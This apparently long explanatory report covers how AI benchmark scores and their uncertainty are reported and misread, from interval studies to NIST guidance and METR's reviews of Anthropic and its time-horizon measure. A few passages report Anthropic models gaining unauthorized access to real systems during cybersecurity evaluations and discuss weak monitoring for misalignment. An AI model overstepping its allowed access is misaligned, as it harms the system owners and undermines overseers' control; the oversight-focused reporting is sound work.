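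The failure has proved easy to reproduce. In two Chinese studies that Lytsy and colleagues review, with 362 and 1,479 participants, about nine in ten accepted at least one false statement. One error is a low threshold for counting someone as confused, and some errors matter more than others. Reading the 95% as the probability that one particular interval contains the true value is mostly harmless on a large benchmark. Expecting 95% of reruns, instead of about 83%, to fall within the original interval is a worse mistake.

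Even so, a bare verdict of "significant" or "not significant" is no better than an interval. In Australian research that Lytsy and colleagues summarize, 39% of students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. Published researchers were shown intervals for two similar studies. Of those who did not mention significance, 95% correctly called the results similar, compared with 40% of those who mentioned it. But the researchers chose how to read the intervals, so those who ignored significance may simply have been better statisticians. A study of 66 doctoral students also found fewer errors with intervals, although abrupt changes in confidence around the significance threshold were more common.

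### Precise averages and unpredictable outcomes

A reader can understand what an interval covers and still use it to answer the wrong question. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) asked people to imagine a boulder-sliding contest on ice with a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 meters on average, compared with 100 for their equally skilled opponent's standard boulder. Single slides varied so much (standard deviation 15.3 meters) that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

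Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, each about 2 meters wide because they were based on 1,000 slides. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which contain 95% of single slides and were about 60 meters wide. Of the 2,351 participants, 1,743 passed an attention check. When the caption matched the chart, the results were:

| | Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | Correct value |
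|---|---|---|---|
| Average believed chance of winning | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Average offer for the special boulder, in Ice Dollars | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

The correct offer is calculated for a player who cares only about average winnings. Adding information about both kinds of interval to the caption reduced the gap between the average offers from 30 to 18, so readers still relied heavily on the picture.

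Participants who saw confidence intervals offered more partly because the chart's axis ran from 99 to 105 meters, which made a 4-meter gap look enormous. In a second experiment, with 1,830 participants after exclusions, Hofman and colleagues redrew that chart on the wider axis used for prediction intervals. The average offer fell from 88 to 70, compared with 52 for prediction intervals, so the axis explained about half of the original difference. The wider axis had much less effect on how likely participants thought they were to win. An animation that showed one random pair of slides after another worked about as well as prediction intervals.

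These participants were members of the public, but later experiments also found significant overestimates among medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. The confidence intervals were correct, but they described the averages, and the participants needed to know about a single slide.

Someone choosing a model for a particular task is in a similar position. A prediction interval would not help with right-or-wrong scores, since it would usually run from 0 to 1, but an evaluator can count outcomes instead, which requires the item-level results. On 100 items like those in the test, E alone would solve about 12, F alone would solve about 9, and both would succeed or both would fail on the other 79. Readers of these counts are unlikely to expect a dramatic improvement from switching to E.

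### Shading and probabilities

Ordinary bar charts have two further problems, according to a 2014 study by Correll and Gleicher that Arawjo summarizes. Viewers consider values inside the colored bar more likely than values equally far beyond its end. They also assume that every value inside an interval is possible and every value outside it is ruled out. In the experiments, people drew more accurate conclusions from a band of color that faded beyond the 95% interval.

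Arawjo proposes a version for AI scores that is solid within the 95% interval, fades to 20% opacity at the limits of the 99% interval and nearly vanishes at 99.9%. This makes the cutoff less abrupt, but all values within the solid part still look equally plausible. For E, the observed 72% would be only about one-seventh as likely if the true score were 68.1% as it would be if the true score were 72%. A violin plot would show this because its width varies with plausibility, and Arawjo notes that it did equally well in the experiments. Neither design accounts for the models having answered the same items, unless the evaluator plots the difference between the two scores instead of the scores themselves.

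Marking the average can also distract from the uncertainty. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) compared four kinds of uncertainty chart, with and without the means marked. They warn that when a design emphasizes means, people may overlook the uncertainty and judge an effect by the distance between two marks. On a leaderboard whose axis runs from 65% to 75%, E's 3-point lead would fill almost a third of the chart.

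Saying that E has a 93% chance of being better avoids these visual misreadings and answers a question many readers have, but it doesn't give the size of the lead. The same calculation gives a 69% chance that E leads by at least 2 points and a 50% chance that it leads by at least 3. A reader might also make the same mistake as the boulder players and expect E to win on 93% of tasks.

The probability that E is better also depends on the prior. Suppose experience suggests that true gaps between such models are centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. That probability then falls to 85%, and the best estimate of E's lead falls to 1.5 points. An evaluator who publishes only the probability should state the prior. The paired difference with its interval is the safer main format, because readers can see both the likely size of the lead and the possibility that there is none.

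### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Developers may fear that an interval will make their results look unreliable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this concern in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global temperatures. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate of 1,484,000 people. A second added a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third instead added a statement that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

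On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop for the range was not statistically significant. Trust in the writers of the report was almost the same with the range (4.58) as without it (4.55), but fell to 4.19 with the sentence.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in 12 countries. The range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source, while the vague sentence reduced both. In a British study of 2,309 people, they found that ranges around projections of future deaths had the same minimal effect. But they cite another study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists than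 people who saw a single number. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of such research, also finds mostly neutral or positive effects and a few negative ones.

This evidence favors printing the interval, but it does not count against written warnings in general. The sentence in these experiments gave neither the reason for the uncertainty nor its size. Readers might react differently to a much more specific warning, such as a note that a toxicity benchmark contains no coded hate speech. Participants were also judging official statistics, and they may be more suspicious of a company that is selling the model it tested.

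Trust is also different from understanding. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the stated uncertainty in their second experiment, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly, though the result was borderline. If readers of AI scores react the same way, they may notice a score's error bar but take little account of its length. An evaluator who wants them to see that a 3-point lead could be due to chance should say so in the text.

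### What practitioners do with scores

*More than Marketing?* (2024), an interview study of how AI practitioners use benchmarks, concludes that scores can mark relative progress, especially in academic research, but that most benchmarks are little help in deciding whether to deploy a model. A score of 80 is better than a score of 70, but the difference is meaningful to a practitioner only if the benchmark's designers had that practical use in mind. The study recommends involving domain experts and affected communities in benchmark design, and concludes that even an ideal benchmark could not replace human evaluation.

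Interviews record what people say they do, so they cannot establish whether those people would read an error bar correctly. But they suggest that a better chart would solve only part of the problem. A law firm choosing between E and F might learn more by trying both on 50 of its own documents and having lawyers mark each result as acceptable or not. If the models disagreed as often as they did on the benchmark, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points. The trial would be far too imprecise to confirm a 3-point lead, but it could reveal that one model is 20 points worse at the firm's own work.

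## When the raw results cannot be published

The law firm could publish its lawyers' verdicts on the two models, but not the documents, which contain its clients' business. Many AI evaluators also have good reasons to keep some material private, even though their item-level results would settle most doubts about a score. Advocates of release accept those reasons, but disagree with more cautious evaluators about how much must stay private and what readers should get instead.

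### Reasons to withhold, and the replies

Evaluators may withhold raw results to avoid contamination, since items published online may end up in training data. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators that suggests keeping questions, answers or both private. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, however, argues that developers can filter test items out of their training data only if they know which items exist, and that outsiders need the items and responses to check whether they did. This argument works for careful developers, but one who wants to cheat could just as easily train on the published items.

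The paper's better reply is that evaluators can hold out some of the items, give access only to verified researchers, or publish everything after a fixed embargo. Held-out items can also be used to test for contamination, since a model that trained on the public items should do better on those than on the held-out ones. This test is weak on a small benchmark. With 500 public and 500 held-out items and a model that scores about 70%, the standard error of the gap is 2.9 points. If contamination had raised the public score by 3 points, the gap would be statistically significant less than one time in five.

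An embargo on the raw results protects the test items while the benchmark is in use. By the time outsiders can examine the results, newer models will probably have replaced the ones tested. An audit then comes too late to help buyers, but it still shows how careful the evaluator was.

Embargoes are of little use for hazardous content, because instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous do not expire, whereas a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed a fix. Evaluators can redact such items instead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous abilities, gives an invented example about modifying a biological agent. The example omits the agent, the modification and the laboratory steps, but keeps the form of the question, the approximate length of each missing passage and the item's difficulty,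 which is at the 54th percentile of the test. Readers can tell that the item calls for a long technical answer and is fairly typical, but not whether the sample answer is correct.

Evaluators who use real medical notes or conversations must protect the people in them. Removing names is often not enough, because other details can identify someone. The safest course is to publish the scores without the text.

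Claims of trade secrecy are the hardest for outsiders to judge. A developer's transcripts may reveal its prompts, its tools or the abilities of an unreleased model, any of which could help a competitor. The transcripts may also embarrass the developer, and readers can't tell whether a passage was deleted to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment. The usual remedy is vetted access, in which an outside reviewer examines the material in confidence and reports on it publicly.

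### Scores without the questions

Item-level results keep much of their value when the evaluator removes the text of the questions. For the earlier paired comparison of models C and D, the evaluator can publish four counts without revealing anything about the questions: the items that both models got right, that both got wrong, that only C got right and that only D got right. A reader can calculate the interval for C's lead from these counts.

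| What the evaluator publishes | What readers can do | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Average and number of items | Calculate a simple interval | Any particular item |
| The four counts for a pair of models | Calculate the paired interval | Which items separate the models |
| Scores for numbered items, without text | Compare any two models, fit a mixed model, find items that strong models fail | Whether the answer key is right |
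| The same scores, with subject and group labels | Calculate clustered errors, see where a model is weak | Whether the key and labels are right |
| A few redacted items | Judge the type of question | Whether those items are typical |

If evaluators publish scores by item number but keep the items secret, a reader could spot an item that the best models fail and weaker ones solve, but only the evaluator could check it for mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues began their search for faulty airline tasks with statistics of this kind, then needed the transcripts to establish what was wrong. Evaluators could partly make up for this by answering questions about numbered items.

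Publishing scores by question number is unsafe when the questions are public and only the answers are secret, because anyone who can have three different answers to a four-option question marked can work out the right one. In other cases, contamination, hazardous content and privacy are poor reasons for publishing only an average.

### The STREAM standard

Developers often release a model report with a new model, describing its abilities and the safety tests they ran. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for reports on chemical and biological tests, with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat that a test is meant to detect, how evaluators built and graded the test, how they brought out the model's abilities, the results, any human baseline and the conclusions. On each criterion, a report earns half a point for the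 minimum and a full point for meeting the stricter requirements. These are some of the rules that matter most for judging a score:

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | How many items the model attempted | For a shortened test, the original number and how the evaluator chose the subset |
| Uncertainty | A measure such as a standard error or confidence interval, with the confidence level for any interval | The number of runs, with the uncertainty in text, a table or a clearly labeled graph |
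| Sample item | One item and answer, redacted if necessary | Whether the item is representative |
| Automated grader | Whether anyone checked it against people or another grader | A measure of agreement, or the reason for not checking |
| Human baseline | Summary scores | Their uncertainty, and any differences between the human and AI tests |

The uncertainty rule would end unlabeled intervals, but it lets evaluators choose which interval to report. In McCaslin and colleagues' model answer, a fictional system averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Another of their examples reports the same average with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the spread between runs, the standard error for ten runs is 2.6 points, which gives almost the same interval as the model answer. Like the intervals for Terminal-Bench, this one omits the uncertainty that comes from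 the choice of questions, yet the report could still receive full credit.

When a test is meant to rule out a dangerous ability, a greater worry is that the evaluator failed to bring out what the model can do. STREAM therefore also gives credit for reporting results under other conditions. In its example, the same system's score rises from 47.3% to 63.7% with extra scaffolding, a higher resource limit and the best of five attempts. The interval around the first score does not reflect this possible increase. Elsewhere, McCaslin and colleagues illustrate a rule under which a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. Under that rule, the first score would be reassuring, but the second would call for further tests.

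Under the standard, a developer can omit sensitive details without losing credit if the report confirms that an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, has received them and can vouch for them. Credit depends only on the reporting. A thorough description of a badly flawed test can earn full marks because it gives outside experts what they need to find the flaws.

Before finishing STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two recent model reports to test the standard's wording, then clarified the criteria in response. They were not auditing the companies. The survey by Reuel and colleagues gives a rough idea of current practice, though it covers general benchmarks and uses a different checklist. For a typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation fields were filled in. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers'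 records contained 0.0% of the basic settings needed for a rerun and the outside parties' contained 16.6%. Some of that gap may exist because the survey's databases can miss a setting that a developer mentions only in a long document.

### Guidance from governments

NIST published a draft of its own guidance, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices for developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators. They cover choosing a benchmark to suit the purpose, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. The draft's advice on analysis and reporting includes considering whether to publish item-level results. NIST also asked readers which practices were established and which were still emerging. The international network's July guidance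 still cited the draft.

The network's document also gives advice on reporting changes made during a test. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts to get the best performance from a model should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. With that record, readers can see whether a high score came from one sensible correction or from fifty attempts. The guidance does not cover how to interpret the results.

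The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the method is free of faults), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others get the same result when they repeat the work). Developers who sign the code send their model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which can therefore examine details that the public does not see. The developers need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce serious risks.

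### Secret test data at NIST

A government body can also run the tests itself. NIST announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation program (AITE) on July 27, 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that NIST keeps the test data out of developers' reach. Researchers can contribute original data and a task, and NIST tests leading models on them and sends back a comparison. Developers can submit a model and learn how it compares with competitors on all available tasks.

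The program starts with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. NIST plans four phases. Participation is voluntary, and the first phase is open to only a few outside models and tasks.

Secret data prevent contamination, which is better than trying to detect it afterwards. They don't prevent the other errors that a confidence interval doesn't account for, and they make some of these harder for outsiders to find. If part of an answer key were wrong, readers would depend on NIST or the contributor to notice. Developers could also submit many versions of a model and publish only the best score, as on Arena, unless the program limited submissions or disclosed them all. NIST cautions against assuming that results on so few tasks predict performance in all real-world uses, and says that publishing a result doesn't mean it endorses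 the product.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Claims about the safety of all of a company's AI systems depend on evidence that doesn't fit in a benchmark table, including internal records and staff interviews. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such claims, and its public version is redacted. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, has read fuller versions of Anthropic's reports and published reviews of them. Two of STREAM's eight authors work at METR.

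METR (2025) obtained unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation for its first review of this kind. It found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked, but METR's procedures at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report, which put the risk of a catastrophe from automated research at very low. METR agreed with that conclusion, but only because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The report relied partly on a small survey of how people used the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Reviewers can easily find such a mistake if they have the individual answers, but a summary makes it almost impossible to find.

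*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the August report's argument about misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review, published on October 20, relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept all its conclusions.

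The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models' abilities were still limited. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review learn that the public version gives too favorable a view of the monitoring, but they cannot examine the examples and decide for themselves how much those examples matter.

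A company's right to veto a review affects readers even if the company never uses it, because readers would not hear about a blocked review. If half of all reviews were critical and companies blocked half of those, only a third of the published reviews would be critical.

### The November assessment

METR had much more access for its next project, an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half employees working inside the company between mid-August and late October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models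 for the work. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked that person's work.

The published estimates compare the recent rate of improvement with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
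| Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index, under other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval excludes a speed-up as small as 1.1, but some of the alternative analyses do not. A reader with only these figures could reasonably doubt that much had changed. METR had further evidence for its judgment, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential material from helping its competitors move faster.

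Under the agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

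A summary can mislead without containing a false number. METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

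A developer that cannot publish the evidence for an estimate can usually still publish how uncertain the estimate is. Readers could learn from the public sentence that the estimate was below 2, but not how close to 2 it was. Trade secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving this out, since competitors would have learned very little from "just under 2, and possibly more".

### What readers take on trust

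Readers who accept METR's figure of about 2 must trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see. This requires a lot of trust, because METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. This may be right, but readers cannot check it. They would have better grounds for believing METR's figure if a second team examined the same evidence and independently arrived at a similar one.

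Readers also rely on METR's independence. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Its record offers some reassurance, since it has repeatedly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and has now objected to the redactions in public. But the company still controls what a reviewer can examine. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models' abilities and working on safety. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but suggests that Congress, which unlike METR would not need the company's permission, should subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

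Even a cooperative company may not know what its records contain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations, which found three incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. If Anthropic had shared only the original set, METR might not have been able to tell that it was incomplete.

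## METR's time horizon, reported in all these ways

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, is much easier to check than its reviews of Anthropic, because METR publishes the scores and code behind it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a way to describe the abilities of AI systems in human terms. The paper's chart of time horizons against release dates became a standard reference in arguments about the speed of AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that The New York Times compared it to Moore's law.

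### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (an ordinary average would give two and a half). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average but no knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is therefore closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the code could do. METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and relies on an expert's estimate for these.

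Each model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t. The two unknowns are h, which sets the position of the curve, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that one family can't dominate the fit.

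Rearranging the formula gives the length at which the model has any chosen chance of success:

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the fraction is 1, so the 50% horizon is h, whatever the slope. At p = 0.8 the fraction is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that h is roughly 12 hours and β is roughly 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. If β were 1 and h were the same, it would be 3 hours.

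The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long an AI can work by itself. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 was therefore closer to model B, which always solved the same half of its items, than to model A, which had an even chance on each.

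### From under 2 hours to over 20

METR calculates its intervals with a three-stage bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts within each chosen task. It refits the curve to this artificial dataset and repeats the process many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Because the bootstrap redraws the tasks as well as the attempts, the interval describes performance on similar tasks in general, as generalized accuracy does.

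For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who led the original paper, wrote for METR in early 2026 that readers should take those limits literally, and said he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval is wide mainly because the suite had only 170 tasks, ranging in length from seconds to many hours, and because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. More attempts at the same tasks would barely have narrowed the interval.

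The interval is also lopsided. The estimate is 2.7 times the lower limit, while the upper limit is 4.2 times the estimate. Some lopsidedness in hours is natural for a quantity that grows by multiplication. A factor of 2.7 in both directions would give a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 12 hours 46 minutes. The rest comes from a shortage of long tasks. With about 80 families, each artificial dataset leaves out any given family about 37% of the time. When it leaves out several long tasks that the model failed, the remaining data do little to limit how far the curve extends to the right. The lower limit varies less because there are plenty of shorter tasks.

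In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The horizons, in minutes with 95% intervals, changed as follows:

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
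| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from more than 21 hours to about 12. (The earlier announcement had put it at 20 hours 25 minutes, and random resampling probably explains the difference.) But METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. The other 26 lengths are guesses that the bootstrap treats as exact, so part of the new precision depends on them.

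Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. This is only weakly reassuring, because the two suites share most of their tasks. The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, which made progress look faster. No single interval could show this pattern. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

At the same time, METR switched its harness from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, and the two intervals overlapped almost completely. But a paired test across tasks showed that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria. The separate intervals did not show this difference because most of their width comes from the choice of tasks, which was the same for both harnesses. For the same reason,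 METR's intervals overstate the uncertainty in a comparison between two models.

### Refitting the curve

In March 2026, Alexander Barry examined for METR how much the horizons depended on the analysis, partly because METR had just corrected a mistake. Its software had been penalizing steep slopes, a common technique called regularization, which made every curve slightly too flat. This inflated the 50% horizons of recent models, and the correction lowered some of them by up to 20%. The mistake also tended to lower the horizons of weak models, so it probably made growth look a little faster than it was. The bootstrap could not have exposed the mistake, because METR fitted every artificial dataset with the same penalty.

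Barry then varied the method deliberately. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model, because its horizon was closest to the upper end of the suite:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes changed to a success | about 9 h |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
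| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Better results on short tasks can lower the 50% horizon because of how the logistic curve is fitted. A curve steep enough to match the results on long tasks predicts almost certain success on very short ones. With h at 9 hours and β at 0.95, for example, the predicted success rate on a one-minute task is 99.7%. Models occasionally fail such tasks, and each failure counts heavily against a steep curve, so the fitted curve is flatter and extends further to the right. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon by a quarter and almost doubles the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

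Barry compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results. The version with a single slope for all models predicted best, though several others came close. A reader could reasonably prefer its estimate of 8 hours to the published 12.

The fall to about 7 hours on private tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks whose text is public. Opus 4.6 solved one of them on every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had never solved it, and Opus 4.6 did far better on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. Opus 4.6 is also good at this kind of optimization work on other tasks. Barry attributes the fall to the small number of long tasks, which means that a handful of tasks can move a horizon by hours. This seems the most likely explanation,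 but a reader without access to the checks would worry about the same figures.

### Errors in the human times

METR calculates its interval as if the length of each task were known. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. When METR can average the times from four successful attempts, the factor for human times shrinks to about 1.6.

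Random errors of this kind tend to inflate the horizon. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times were overestimated, so a model that solves some of them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The best guess was a reduction of about 30% for leading models, but anything from no change to a 60% reduction was plausible. As a simpler check, Barry capped every task at 8 hours. That lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%, so they don't depend much on a few greatly overestimated lengths.

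The published interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and every figure in the table above lies inside it. Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally produce estimates within METR's intervals and that the selection of tasks remains the largest source of uncertainty. But the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below, while nearly all of Barry's changes lowered the estimate. Someone who saw only the interval would have had no reason to favor its lower half.

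Counting failed human attempts, by contrast, would raise the horizons. METR ignores people who tried a task and gave up, although an unsuccessful five-hour attempt suggests that the task takes longer than five hours. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included those attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, so the true correction is probably smaller. ErnestScribbler also found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times made the intervals 14% wider.

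### What outsiders did with the data

METR's public files list the result of each run and a human time for each task, and they distinguish measured times from estimates. They don't include individual people's times or the text of most tasks. METR has made about 15% of the tasks public and keeps the rest private so that they stay out of training data. Outsiders can check the curve-fitting, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgment that the tasks are fair.

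Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, used the files to test the assumption in METR's curve that each doubling of a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all 26 AI systems in the data, which was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a typical 30-minute task in the suite is barely harder than a 2-minute one. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

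Their curves also predicted results on held-out task families better than the logistic curve, on all twelve scoring measures they tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the methods nearly agree. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to minutes, the plot matched METR's chart almost perfectly (R² of 0.996, where 1 is an exact match). The chart therefore seems to track growing ability well, even where its horizon estimates in minutes are misleading.

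*BRIDGE* (2026) also used METR's data to estimate how long people would need for tasks in SWE-bench Verified and other benchmarks that lack exact human times. It first fitted an item-response model to AI results from several benchmarks together, which gave each task a difficulty. On METR's tasks, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and *BRIDGE* used the fitted line to convert difficulty into time for the other tasks. However, the relationship can be flat over part of the range even when the overall fit is good. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, difficulty alone can't distinguish between them.

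A broader criticism is that the data can't show what kind of growth is under way. In early 2026, an outside analyst fitted four growth curves to the newer results: one exponential, two that grow faster than exponentially, and one that levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would probably rule some of them out. The analyst added the older models' results, and the four curves still fitted about equally well.

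METR defends the exponential on the grounds that it fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Because growth has shown no sign of slowing, METR rejects a curve that levels off, but it also points out that the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential. That rather supports the critics, because the results so far are compatible with a slowdown that has yet to begin. The choice of curve has large consequences. In one forecasting model Kwa mentions, changing a single assumption about how much growth accelerates can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

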